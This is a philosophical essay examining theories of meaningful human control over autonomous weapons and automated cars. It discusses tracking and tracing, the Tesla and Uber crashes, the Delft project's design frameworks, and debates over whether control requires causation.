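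Nozick's conditions are stricter than anything Fischer and Ravizza asked of people. Fischer compares strong responsiveness to Nozick's idea of tracking what is best, and he and Ravizza rejected strong responsiveness as too demanding a requirement for people. Requiring it of a machine is more reasonable. Marcia is responsible even though it would take a fire to get her off the sofa, but nobody should license a car that brakes for pedestrians only in extreme cases.

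However, if tracking had to be perfect, the car without pedals would not have been under meaningful human control if it killed a pedestrian, because it would have failed to track the reasons to spare that person. Control would be absent in exactly the cases where people want to know who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by requiring only reasonable reliability, with a threshold that depends on the purpose. A car that nearly always brakes for pedestrians can then be under control even when it fails to brake. Tracing is still needed to identify who is responsible for the death, because the car's good record does not.

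### Tracing an outcome to a person

Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to that person instead.

When a machine is involved, responsibility for an outcome can trace back to more people. Modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that swerve faster than a pilot could. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must check, or have others check, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a later collision that he could no longer prevent. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace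 back to one of them who failed in their own duty. Designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

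The same person needs to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but think the army is responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together the two groups have the necessary understanding, but no one person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

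### A weapon and a car

Writers on autonomous weapons disagreed about whether a person has to decide on each attack. Peter Asaro thought that a person does. Mark Roorda thought NATO's existing targeting procedures could be enough, because commanders who followed them would use such weapons only where the weapons would act as intended.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war on that battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off at once. She may be unable to make these judgments even if she is ordered to. They also think the robots of 2018 could not track the legal reasons that matter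 in war, such as the difference between a civilian and a fighter. Their theory therefore counts against using those weapons without supervision, but it leaves open that better ones could be under control.

A weapon can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war in an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, it responds to her reasons, and she understands it, so she controls it and is to blame. This result is sensible, since a murderer also controls his knife. But it means that meaningful human control is at most part of what makes a machine acceptable.

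Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated driving system should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes also unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later worked out tracking for cars in more detail, and others dispute whose reasons should count.

Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the car. If it cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, a city can keep it away from them with separate lanes. On this theory, replacing the zebra crossing with a footbridge could bring the car without pedals under control, even though the commuter inside would be no more able to stop it.

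Tracing for cars depends partly on training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence about whether drivers can do what a design requires of them, and new forms of training and licensing where they cannot. They also say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take steps to prevent bad outcomes. So their theory still requires someone to be able to change what happens, though she may have to use that ability months before the trip.

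### Owning a mechanism that others built

Tracing is meant to play the role for machines that ownership plays for people. One worry is that a car's software is not the driver's own in the way that her habits of deliberation are, because engineers she has never met wrote it. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism that someone else has implanted is a standard example of one that a person does not own.

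An example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use for another purpose provides a good reply. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, even though she did not make it and it does not respond to reasons, because she knew what she was relying on. Ownership therefore requires her to have relied on the thing knowingly, but not to have built it. Nearly everyone understands a coin, but the commuter doesn't understand her car's software in that way, so the comparison fits the manufacturer's engineers better than it fits her.

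The tracing condition is also ambiguous about how a person must see herself. Fischer and Ravizza require her to believe that others may fairly blame her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that she be in a position to understand this. But they also say that a weapon may be out of control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs. The weaker requirement seems better for machines. If control required the belief itself, a company could put its cars beyond anyone's control, and perhaps anyone's blame, by employing people who never thought about their responsibility.

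A larger difference is that the two conditions can point to different people. When Jones acts, both the mechanism and the reasons it responds to are his. A car might track the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic laws, while its behaviour traces to an engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare untraceable systems to brainwashed people, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to their own. A car that follows the legislators' reasons while the engineer is responsible for it looks uncomfortably similar. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the engineer has adopted the legislators' reasons by building the car to follow them, much as a careful driver makes the law's reasons her own. This answer works if the engineer agrees with the rules, but less well if she thinks one is dangerous and her employer makes her follow it.

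A manufacturer can also replace a car's software overnight, and the engineer who took responsibility for the old version may have left the company. Whether she still owns the mechanism depends on whether the new version counts as the same one, and Fischer admits he has no explicit criterion for when two mechanisms are of the same kind. He can leave this vague for people because the clear cases are enough for his purposes, but a court investigating a crash would need to know whether the mechanism was the same.

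One can hold people responsible for a machine without saying that they own its decisions. Fischer has a separate account of consequences outside the body, in which a person has guidance control of a consequence if her movement came from a responsive mechanism and the consequence was suitably sensitive to how she moved. Taken literally, this gives the commuter guidance control of the pedestrian's death, because the car would have gone another way if she had typed a different address. Fischer treats what a person knows as a separate condition of responsibility, so the commuter would presumably escape blame because she could not have foreseen the crash. But then her responsibility depends entirely on foresight, and the difficulty of foreseeing what machines will do helped create the responsibility gap.

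Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person can be fully to blame for what another agent freely does if she intentionally created the conditions that caused it. If this extends to machines, it covers the commander who sends a weapon on an unlawful attack, regardless of who built it. It is much less useful for the car without pedals, because its engineers never intended anyone to die.

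## 2019 to 2023: The argument that full automation can leave people in control

A machine under meaningful human control responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open who those people are and which of their reasons count. The commuter, the pedestrian, the manufacturer's engineers and the legislators may want different things from the same car. From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at TU Delft tried to turn the theory into something designers could use. In their synthesis of the project's results, Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and it does not require anyone to be operating the machine.

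Members of the project also argued directly against the inverse relation, claiming that more automation can even bring more human control.

### Reasons close to a movement and far from it

Suppose the supervised car steers right on the way home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that several explanations can be true at once: the driver wants to leave the motorway, to go home, to get an early night, and to do well at work the next day. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because an explanation of an action can expand to include more of the reasons behind it or contract to include fewer.

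Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons are close in time to what the car does and explain it in detail. Distal reasons are further away and more complex, and they affect the car's behaviour only through more proximal ones. For example, a driver carries out her plan to go home by taking a certain road, which she does by braking, turning and accelerating at the right moments. The scale is continuous, so the rows below show only some of the points on it.

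| Reason | Michon's level | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| To brake or steer right now | Operational | The driver |
| To overtake the car in front | Tactical | The driver |
| To get home safely | Strategic | The driver or passenger |
| To obey the law or protect life | None | Legislators and society |

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, gives an example from the middle of the scale. If a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way she finds smooth.

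The last row matters most to the argument. Michon's levels all describe the tasks of one driver, so a driver who hands over tasks has control at fewer levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add norms and values, because the philosopher Joseph Raz had argued that these are also reasons for action. People other than the driver can hold these reasons, and a car can respond to them while its passenger does nothing.

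### A vehicle on Mars

A reason's place on the scale depends on its order among the other reasons, so a highly proximal reason can still come well before the movement. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine somebody on Earth who wants a vehicle on Mars to steer away from a crater. The vehicle obeys perfectly, but with a delay of around 14 minutes. They still count the intention to steer as highly proximal, because the delay is the same for all the reasons and leaves their order unchanged.

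This is right about the order, but the operator may still lose the vehicle. At 5 centimetres per second, the vehicle travels 42 metres in the 14 minutes a command takes to reach it. If the picture of the crater also took 14 minutes to reach Earth, the vehicle travels 84 metres before the command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. That is too late if the picture shows a crater 60 metres ahead. The proximity scale ranks reasons by how directly they explain what a machine does, and a high rank does not mean that anyone can change the machine's behaviour in time.

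But the example helps Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in another way. An operator who cannot steer around the crater can still want the vehicle to stay out of craters. The vehicle needs more automation to respond to this more distal reason by detecting and avoiding craters itself.

### Which reason wins

People's reasons often conflict, so a designer needs a policy for choosing between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer one with two rules, which amount to the following:

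1. The car ignores any reason that clashes with a more distal one, and may follow any other.
2. Of the reasons that the first rule allows, the car follows the most proximal.

They illustrate the policy with two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts her autopilot and steers by hand, and the car lets her. When she is about to hit a wreck she hasn't seen, the car swerves around it, because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same place with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. His plan to go home gives way to a legal duty to rescue people, which is more distal still.

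Lucy's car helps her do what she wanted all along, whereas John's car defeats both his immediate intention and his plan for the evening. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars like John's. Their policy, which puts safety and social rules ahead of individual freedom, is only an example, and other policies could give drivers more say.

The policy can also produce bad results by its own standards. Suppose a driver has to cross a solid white line to avoid a collision. Her intention conflicts with a traffic rule, which is more distal, so under the policy the car should keep her in her lane and let her crash. The value of protecting life supports crossing the line and is perhaps more distal than the traffic rule, but the policy's first rule blocks any proximal reason that conflicts with even one more distal reason. A better policy would have to weigh the distal reasons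 against each other, or include the exceptions that traffic law already allows. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) recommends tracking as a basis for guidelines partly because tracking, unlike rigid rules, can take account of the reasoning behind human decisions.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also respond to the doubt that a car could recognise reasons and conflicts between them. They reply that the car doesn't have to do this alone, because the system they have in mind includes people, laws and roads. Separate lanes for cyclists, for example, can reduce how much the car has to recognise.

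### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road, so this was level 2 automation. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

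The NTSB, the US safety board, found the car's steering and brakes in working order. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking had not activated. A witness said nothing had blocked the two drivers' view of each other. Habib writes in *Investigation PE 16-007*, a report on the road-safety agency's inquiry, that data from the car showed the driver had taken no braking, steering or other action.

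Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so he had a working override. The car also did what he wanted when he let it drive. They argue that if only his proximal reasons counted, the car would largely have passed the tracking test.

But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that reason in two ways. It did not detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not pull over, and it later failed to detect the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the result a control gap. The driver had stopped carrying out his general plan himself, and the car could not always carry it out for him.

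Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, reach a similar conclusion about this crash, the Uber crash and a 2018 collision between a Tesla and a parked police car. They see no gap if control just means operating the car, because the software drives until the driver takes over, whether or not he is ready. They find a gap when they ask who met the conditions for meaningful human control. The drivers could be expected to know that they might be blamed, but probably could not monitor the car as well as they were supposed to. The designers knew the cars' limits, but many companies used disclaimers to avoid responsibility.

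Their argument about tracking is weaker. Their main evidence that the cars were not tracking human reasons is that the cars failed to brake, but a reasonably reliable system can still fail once. The NTSB provides better evidence. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, and added that Autopilot's design had "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". The design allowed such disengagement on every trip, including those that ended safely, which suggests that the car was poorly controlled before the lorry appeared.

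Defining control as the capacity to intervene can explain much of this too, because an inattentive driver has little control despite his brake pedal. Both sides could recommend a car that checks whether its driver is watching and pulls over if he isn't. They disagree about a car that would have seen the lorry and braked without him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that such automation can increase meaningful human control, because the car responds more reliably to the plan to arrive safely. If control is the capacity to intervene, the car would have saved his life without giving him any more control.

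The car was doing 74 miles per hour where the limit was 65. The two-rule policy would have prevented it from going that fast, because the law is a more distal reason than a driver's wish to hurry. The kind of control that might have saved this driver would therefore also have overridden his choice of speed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) supports that result by distinguishing normative reasons, which ought to count, from whatever considerations happen to move the user. A car that responds only to the latter is not under meaningful human control.

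### Why the choice may be a false one

In 2023, Mecacci and colleagues extended the argument to city streets, where automated cars mix with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers. Their argument starts from three strategies that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had discussed.

Manufacturers could make automated cars imitate human drivers, which would make the cars easier to predict. But human drivers speed, and a company that programs its cars to speed is in effect changing a law it has no authority to change. Governments could instead make people behave more like the machines, with speed limiters, alcohol locks or even wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian takes a risk. That would reduce people's freedom and privacy. Or engineers could automate the car only partly and have it return control to the driver in difficult situations, but the driver might not be ready.

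The first two strategies accept full automation and lose some human control, while handing situations back to the driver keeps that control but leaves the car only partly automated. Mecacci and colleagues reject this choice because it assumes that controlling a car means operating it. They say that if a fully automated car reliably responds to the reasons of people who understand it and accept responsibility for it, those people control it even when they are far away and doing nothing.

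An engineer who wrote the software could be one of these people, and so could a policymaker who regulated its use. The Uber crash makes this easier to believe. According to Calvert and colleagues, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and, 1.3 seconds before impact, determined that it had to brake. But its emergency braking was disabled, and its designers had not programmed it to alert the operator. Whoever made those decisions had some control over what the car did that night, even though they were not in it.

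Mecacci and colleagues would bring the driver back wherever no other arrangement better meets the conditions for meaningful human control, so they do not want to abolish steering wheels. Whether the influence of distant engineers and legislators is causal is contested.

### Three people at a zebra crossing

Mecacci and colleagues design a rule for a zebra crossing to show how a city might share out this kind of control. They put pedestrians and cyclists at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, the car's designers at level 3 and the road authority at level 4. A lower level means an earlier claim on the car, and pedestrians come before drivers because they are more vulnerable. This is a moral decision that does not follow from the proximity scale.

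The car starts at level 1 and moves up until it finds people whose reasons are compatible with those of everyone above them. It then does what those people want.

| Situation | Whose reasons the car follows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses lawfully | The pedestrian's | The car stops |
| A pedestrian blocks the road to annoy drivers | The driver's, within the law | The driver may honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian or leave the car to a preset response |
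| A driver refuses to stop for a lawful pedestrian | The pedestrian's | The car rejects the driver's commands and stops |

The obstructive pedestrian loses any influence over the traffic, but the law still forbids the driver to run them over. The rule removes a weakness of very cautious cars, which a prankster could otherwise block for hours.

Mecacci and colleagues consider the objection that pedestrians always want cars to go more slowly, so drivers would never get their way. They answer that pedestrians also value things other than safety, such as freedom, and that a city could allow some speeding where the danger is low. This answer is surprising because they object to companies legalising speeding by design, though here the road authority would presumably make the decision.

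The driver who refuses to stop is the hardest case for their argument. They write that the vehicle "will reject operational control", so when she presses the accelerator, nothing happens. At that moment the car has become more automated and she has less control over it, as the inverse relation predicts.

A driver who is happy to stop is not much better off. She is like Jones in Frankfurt's example, and the car is like Black, because it lets her do what she wants but would have prevented her from doing anything else. Mecacci and colleagues count road users as in control as long as their reasons fit with those of the people above them, and say the system withdraws control when they don't. A driver could reasonably complain that she never really had control if she would lose it by disagreeing.

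They could reply that somebody still controls the car, since the pedestrian's wish to cross and the legislators' wish to protect pedestrians both determine what it does. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks full automation leaves nobody in control, but not to the driver. It also weakens Mecacci and colleagues' claim that their approach keeps the whole system under control "rather than simply trading it across its users". At this crossing, the pedestrian gains control because the driver loses it, though most people would gladly accept that trade.

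### Does anyone have to be able to steer?

Tracing requires a person who understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. Mecacci and colleagues add that this person must also be able to steer its behaviour "if required by the specific system's design". So someone must be able to take over the supervised car, because its designers rely on a driver to correct its mistakes, but nobody has to be able to steer the car without pedals.

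This makes the requirement seem too easy to avoid, since a manufacturer can escape it by removing the pedals. The engineers would still have to understand the car and accept blame for it. If they take that seriously, they will want some way to correct the car, but the wording does not guarantee that they have one.

Mecacci and colleagues say that designers should make sure the system never responds to the reasons of people who are unfit to be controllers, and that pedestrians may need education for their new role. A six-year-old on the zebra crossing doesn't understand automated cars and cannot take responsibility for one, so the rule, taken literally, means that the car should ignore the child's reasons for crossing. The car would still stop, because the road authority wants it to protect children, but then the child is someone the car protects, not one of its controllers. The same is probably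 true of most adults who cross the road.

The Delft project also developed a way to score tracing, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. An assessor gives marks on a six-point scale for four things:

- whether anyone or anything exerts operational control
- whether a human is involved
- how well a human understands the system
- how well a human understands their moral responsibility for it

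The assessor takes the highest mark any agent gets on each of the four items, and the lowest of these marks becomes the final score. In a test case, a car that either a person or software could drive scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 for each kind of understanding. Its final score was 2 out of 5 because people's understanding was poor, despite the high mark for operational control.

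But the method has a flaw. Suppose an engineer understands the car perfectly but accepts no responsibility, while the driver accepts full responsibility but understands nothing. Taking the highest mark on each item gives the car full marks for both kinds of understanding, even though the original theory counts this as a responsibility gap because no single person has both.

There is some evidence that the gap is real. The project's researchers held a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners also urged manufacturers not to make monitoring a key part of the driver's job. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that the project relied mostly on desk research and simulations, and the pandemic reduced a planned large simulator experiment to two studies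 with one participant each. The project produced a theory and some tools but did not show that real cars built this way keep people in control.

### From a theory to design requirements

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the theory usable for any autonomous system. He reviews work on weapons, cars and healthcare, draws nine principles from it, and groups the people who can influence a machine into three layers.

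The machine and its user are at the centre of the framework, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The designers, the people who train users, and the machine's immediate surroundings form the next layer. Government, regulators and society make up the outer layer. A designer who uses the framework has to identify everyone in these layers, work out how each can affect the machine, and check that they have the knowledge and ability to do it. Calvert calls these links the chain of control.

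The framework also covers how control can improve over time. "Proximal updating" happens when a user learns from experience or the software learns from its own driving. "Distal updating" happens when someone further away makes a change, such as a manufacturer sending out new software or a regulator changing the rules. The commuter cannot brake her car, which has no pedals, but if such cars keep stopping too late at zebra crossings, public anger might push the regulator to make the manufacturer fix the braking.

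Calvert admits that tracking is harder to build into the framework than tracing. His diagram can show that a regulator influences a car, but not whether the car does what the regulator intended. Designers have to define the relevant reasons for each system and test whether it follows them. *CARE Drive* (2026) reports some progress in cars whose software consists of separate modules. Researchers have specified the relevant people and their reasons in advance, and had the software choose the path that best fits those reasons. The quality of its choices therefore depends on the quality of the researchers' list.

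Calvert's version of tracing requires more than the 2023 version did. It calls for at least one knowledgeable and capable person "with the ability to act", whether or not the design relies on a driver. He also adds redundancy, which he says the theory lacked, through backups such as a remote supervisor who can help if the user and the machine fail. For hospitals, he suggests that doctors approve a computer's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Calvert says people can have meaningful human control without operating the machine, but he still wants someone who can stop a mistake that could kill a patient.

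## Since 2023: Whether responsiveness to reasons can do without causation

A doctor who rejects a computer's diagnosis changes what happens to a patient, but in 2023 Mecacci and colleagues described a kind of control that seems to need no such effect. They wrote that meaningful human control is "not grounded on a direct causal intervention", in which someone acts on a machine, but on a rational one, in which people guide the machine by expressing their reasons. They may have meant that people can control a machine from far away through a long chain of causes, which few would deny, or that people can control it without causing anything it does, which is much harder to believe.

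### Indirect, partly causal or non-causal

On the indirect reading, controllers do causally influence the machine, but at a distance. The word "direct" supports this reading, as does the example that follows it. Mecacci and colleagues say that people most commonly express their reasons by building a machine with certain social goals and values in mind at every stage, and building a machine is a causal act. They also defend control without "a clear and direct causal connection", which still allows an unclear and indirect one.

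On the partly causal reading, control requires some causal influence, but also something more. Mecacci and colleagues say that the relation between controller and machine is "not exclusively an operational, causal relation", because a person's causal influence on a highly autonomous machine can be extremely weak. A designer might meet the conditions for control rather well with only a loose causal connection to a particular action of the machine. They therefore also consider how directly a person's reason explains the machine's behaviour and makes it understandable.

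On the non-causal reading, the machine's behaviour only has to fit the person's reasons. Mecacci and colleagues say that people can count as controllers "by merely having those systems reliably aligned to their (moral) reasons", even if they are doing nothing at the time. Their zebra crossing example fits this reading best, because a driver who is happy to stop counts as in control even though the car would have stopped anyway.

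They write that the influence is not meant to be "(just) a causal one". The sentence supports the partly causal reading if "just" is included and the non-causal reading if it is left out. Most of their examples involve engineers and policymakers who affected the machine, so the indirect reading is probably the safest.

Later writers have described the theory both with and without causation. *Human-controllable AI* contrasts the causal links of classical control theory with meaningful human control, which it describes as "abstract coordination" between a machine's behaviour and its controller's reasons and goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the same theory but says that a person who sets a machine's terms in advance "still exercises causal influence" on what it does.

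### Anscombe and Davidson on acting for a reason

The non-causal reading draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), from which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio partly developed their scale of reasons. On their account, Anscombe holds that the concept of intention serves mainly to make sense of what people do, and that physical explanations are better at identifying the causes. If we learn that a man entered a flat to steal, we understand what he was doing but learn nothing about what made his legs move. On this view, a philosopher of action should sort people's reasons and show how they fit together, and need not look for mental causes.

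In the following years, several philosophers argued that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden, for example, held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. Donald Davidson replied in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson agreed that a reason makes an action intelligible, but he pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In an example he took from Melden, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and knows how, and he raises his arm. He has a reason to raise it, but he might have been waving to a friend. To say that he raised it *because* he wanted to signal, we have to add something, and Davidson thought the best candidate was that his reason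 caused the action.

Davidson answered Melden's point about logic by noting that people often describe events in terms of their causes. A burn is an injury described by what caused it, yet the fire is still distinct from the injury. He also argued that a person can know that one thing caused another without knowing a law of nature. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that it did without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Similarly, an engineer's values may have been among the causes of a car's braking, even though nobody can state a law that connects the two.

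People can also be wrong about which of their reasons moved them. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. A carmaker that slows its cars near schools could be in a similar position if it wants both to protect children and to avoid lawsuits. Both reasons make the low speed understandable, but one has to know which of them made a difference to tell whether the car tracks the safety team's reasons or the lawyers'.

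*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing the old consensus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has described his view, that reasons cause actions, as the dominant one. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes it, arguing that Davidson's followers cannot explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another unless they add that it was motivationally stronger, and that philosophers who reject causes can say this too. This reply may work for a person acting on her own reasons. It is less useful when an engineer's reasons are supposed to explain a car's behaviour, because her concern for children's safety, however strong, still has to get into the software.

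Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took the accordion effect from Davidson but followed Anscombe on the role of intentions. In their 2023 paper, they say that judging influence by explanation is traditional in "part of" the history of the philosophy of action, which is accurate, but Davidson does not belong to that part.

### Woodward's test for a cause

On James Woodward's theory of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he explains that an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X, if at all, and that either a person or a natural process can make it. The theory gives a way to check whether a reason made a difference. When X is what somebody wants, one imagines changing what she wants and asks whether the car would then behave differently.

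The change has to be clean because two things can go together without either causing the other. When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but only because low air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore sets four conditions for an intervention on X:

1. It alone fixes X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that brings it about affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
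4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

Someone who moves the barometer's needle according to a coin toss meets these conditions, and no storm follows. Someone who first checks the air pressure and moves the needle to match breaks the third condition, because the pressure also affects the weather. A doctor breaks the second condition if patients recover because taking any pill cheers them up.

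The size of the effect is a subtraction:

effect = (Y when X is set to one value) − (Y when X is set to another)

with everything else in the background the same. If chance plays a part, one subtracts averages instead. Suppose that an engineer's concern for pedestrians leads her to train a car differently, and that it then brakes for them 999 times in 1,000 instead of 990. Her concern did not settle what the car would do on any one occasion, but it did raise the chance of braking. This may be all that Mecacci and colleagues mean by a weak causal influence.

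### The dilemma

Applying this test to the Delft theory creates a dilemma for the non-causal reading. If a clean change in a person's reasons would change what the machine does, then her reasons are among the causes of its behaviour, and her control is causal. If no such change would make any difference, the machine only happens to match her reasons, and it is hard to see why that should count as control.

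Suppose the car without pedals passes a school at 20 km/h. An engineer set this limit two years ago because she wanted to protect children, and she would otherwise have left it at 30. She has since moved to another company. The commuter in the back also wants the car to go slowly there, but passengers cannot change the speed.

| Whose wish, and when | Speed if she wants the car to go slowly | Speed if she does not | Effect |
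|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's, two years ago | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 10 km/h |
| The engineer's, today | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | None |
| The commuter's, today | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | None |

The engineer's old wish is a cause of the car's speed, although she is nowhere near the school and may have forgotten the wish. The car also does what the commuter wants on every trip, but his or her wish is not a cause of its speed, and the car would drive the same way if the commuter stopped caring about children tomorrow.

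A defender of the Delft theory can hardly be satisfied with the commuter's case, because tracking requires the car to behave differently if the relevant reasons are different, a conditional test borrowed from Nozick, and the car fails that test for her. It also fails for the engineer's present wish. Mecacci and colleagues say that a machine should stay aligned with intentions and values that are constantly changing, so a car that follows what someone wanted two years ago needs to receive updates, and sending an update is another causal link.

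A correlation could easily hide the problem. Suppose a road-safety campaign persuaded commuters to care about speed near schools and also persuaded carmakers to make their cars drive more slowly there. In cities that had the campaign, people want slow cars and have them, and in other cities they neither want them nor have them. The cars' speeds correlate with people's wishes because the campaign changed both, but changing one commuter's mind would not change how fast her car drives.

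The second half of the dilemma needs refining, because a cause can have a backup. Suppose a colleague would have entered the limit of 20 if the engineer had not. Removing her wish would then have left the speed the same, although her wish is the reason it is 20. Woodward's account handles such cases by combining two interventions. One holds the colleague to what he actually did, which was nothing, and the other removes the engineer's wish. The speed then rises to 30, so her wish was a cause. Frankfurt's Jones passes the same test if one keeps Black from interfering, so the dilemma doesn't assume that control requires the power to do otherwise. The driver who is happy to stop at the zebra crossing still fails the test, because the pedestrian rule was actually in force, and with it in force her wish makes no difference.

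The test is hardest to apply to the values of a whole society, which are at the far end of the scale of reasons. Woodward considers a similar problem with the Moon, which perhaps nothing could move without also disturbing the tides by another route. His answer is that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the Moon moved without that other disturbance. We have no theory nearly as good for predicting what cars would do if a society stopped valuing life and nothing else about it changed. The claim that a car tracks a society's values may be true, but it is much harder to check than the claim that it tracks an engineer's.

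*CARE Drive* is a method for testing driving models that turn camera images and text directly into decisions, without intermediate steps that an engineer could compare with human reasons. It gives the model explicit written reasons and examines whether its decisions respond to them systematically. Such a test can show that written reasons affect a model's decisions, but someone still has to identify the right reasons and write them down.

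None of this counts against the indirect reading. The engineer influenced the car through causes that ended long ago, and she did not have to be in the car or watching it. But she has no override, and now that she works at another company, she probably can't even change the speed limit. Her reasons caused what the car does, but she can't intervene on it. If that is enough for control, then control is causal but is not the same as the capacity to intervene.

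Causation by reasons probably isn't enough for control, because reasons can cause the right result in the wrong way. Suppose the commuter is so worried about the children that her heart races, which sets off a seat sensor meant to detect medical emergencies, and the car slows. Her wish for a lower speed has caused a lower speed, but she did not control it. Davidson accepted that a reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the person acted. This gives some support to the partly causal reading. A controller's reasons have to make a difference in a way that fits what she had in mind.

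### When a person and a car follow the same rule

One reply is that the dilemma leaves out an option, which is that the commuter and her car may agree because both respond to the same norm. Two good calculators both give 12 for 7 plus 5 without affecting each other, and their agreement is no accident because each is built to add correctly. Similarly, a decent person and a well-made car might both slow down for children because that is the right thing to do.

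The reply is right that "only happens to match" is too dismissive a description of a car that reliably does what a thoughtful passenger would want, and the passenger has good reason to be pleased with such a car. But reliable agreement doesn't amount to control. Two separate calculators give the same answers, yet neither controls the other, because if one breaks, the other still gives the right answer. A car that slows for children whatever its passenger thinks is safer than one that follows her moods, precisely because she does not control its speed.

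A defender could say that whoever set the norm is in control instead. If the norm is a speed limit, legislators set it, and their votes changed what carmakers did. This is a good answer, but it again relies on a causal link. If the norm is a moral truth that nobody set, it is unclear whose control the car would be under, which philosophers have raised as a separate objection to the theory.

### Intentions that come too late

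In *Mechanical Choices* (2020), the philosopher of law Michael Moore argues that people could be in control even if their intentions did not cause their movements. Sartorio's *Causalism Without Causation* (2023) examines this argument. Moore starts from experiments that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983, which detected brain activity, the "readiness potential", before people's intentions to move. On an extreme interpretation, this activity causes both the intention and the movement, and the intention has no effect. Moore accepts this interpretation for the sake of argument.

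In a simplified version of Moore's main example, a man with a paralysed finger can still form the intention to move it. A machine monitors his brain for the activity that always precedes this intention, and sets off a bomb as soon as it detects that activity. The man knows all this and wants the explosion, so he forms the intention, and the bomb goes off. His intention does not cause the explosion, because the machine reacts to the earlier brain activity. Moore thinks the man still controls the explosion, because by forming the intention he controls, non-causally, whether that past activity occurred. Moore limits such control to cases in which the earlier event has to occur if the later one does.

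Sartorio agrees that the man is responsible but gives a simpler explanation. Before he intended to move his finger, he intended to use the machine. That earlier intention caused the brain activity, which caused the explosion, just as he expected. Sartorio explains another of Moore's examples in the same way. A golfer gets a clean hit by concentrating on her follow-through, the part of the swing that comes after the hit. Setting herself up for the follow-through can cause both it and the clean hit, even though the follow-through itself can't cause the hit.

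Sartorio also adapts an argument about causation from the philosopher David Lewis. Two effects of one cause can be so closely tied that the second never occurs without the first, yet the second does not cause the first. Sartorio argues that the second doesn't control the first either, since ordinary people have no control over particular events in the past.

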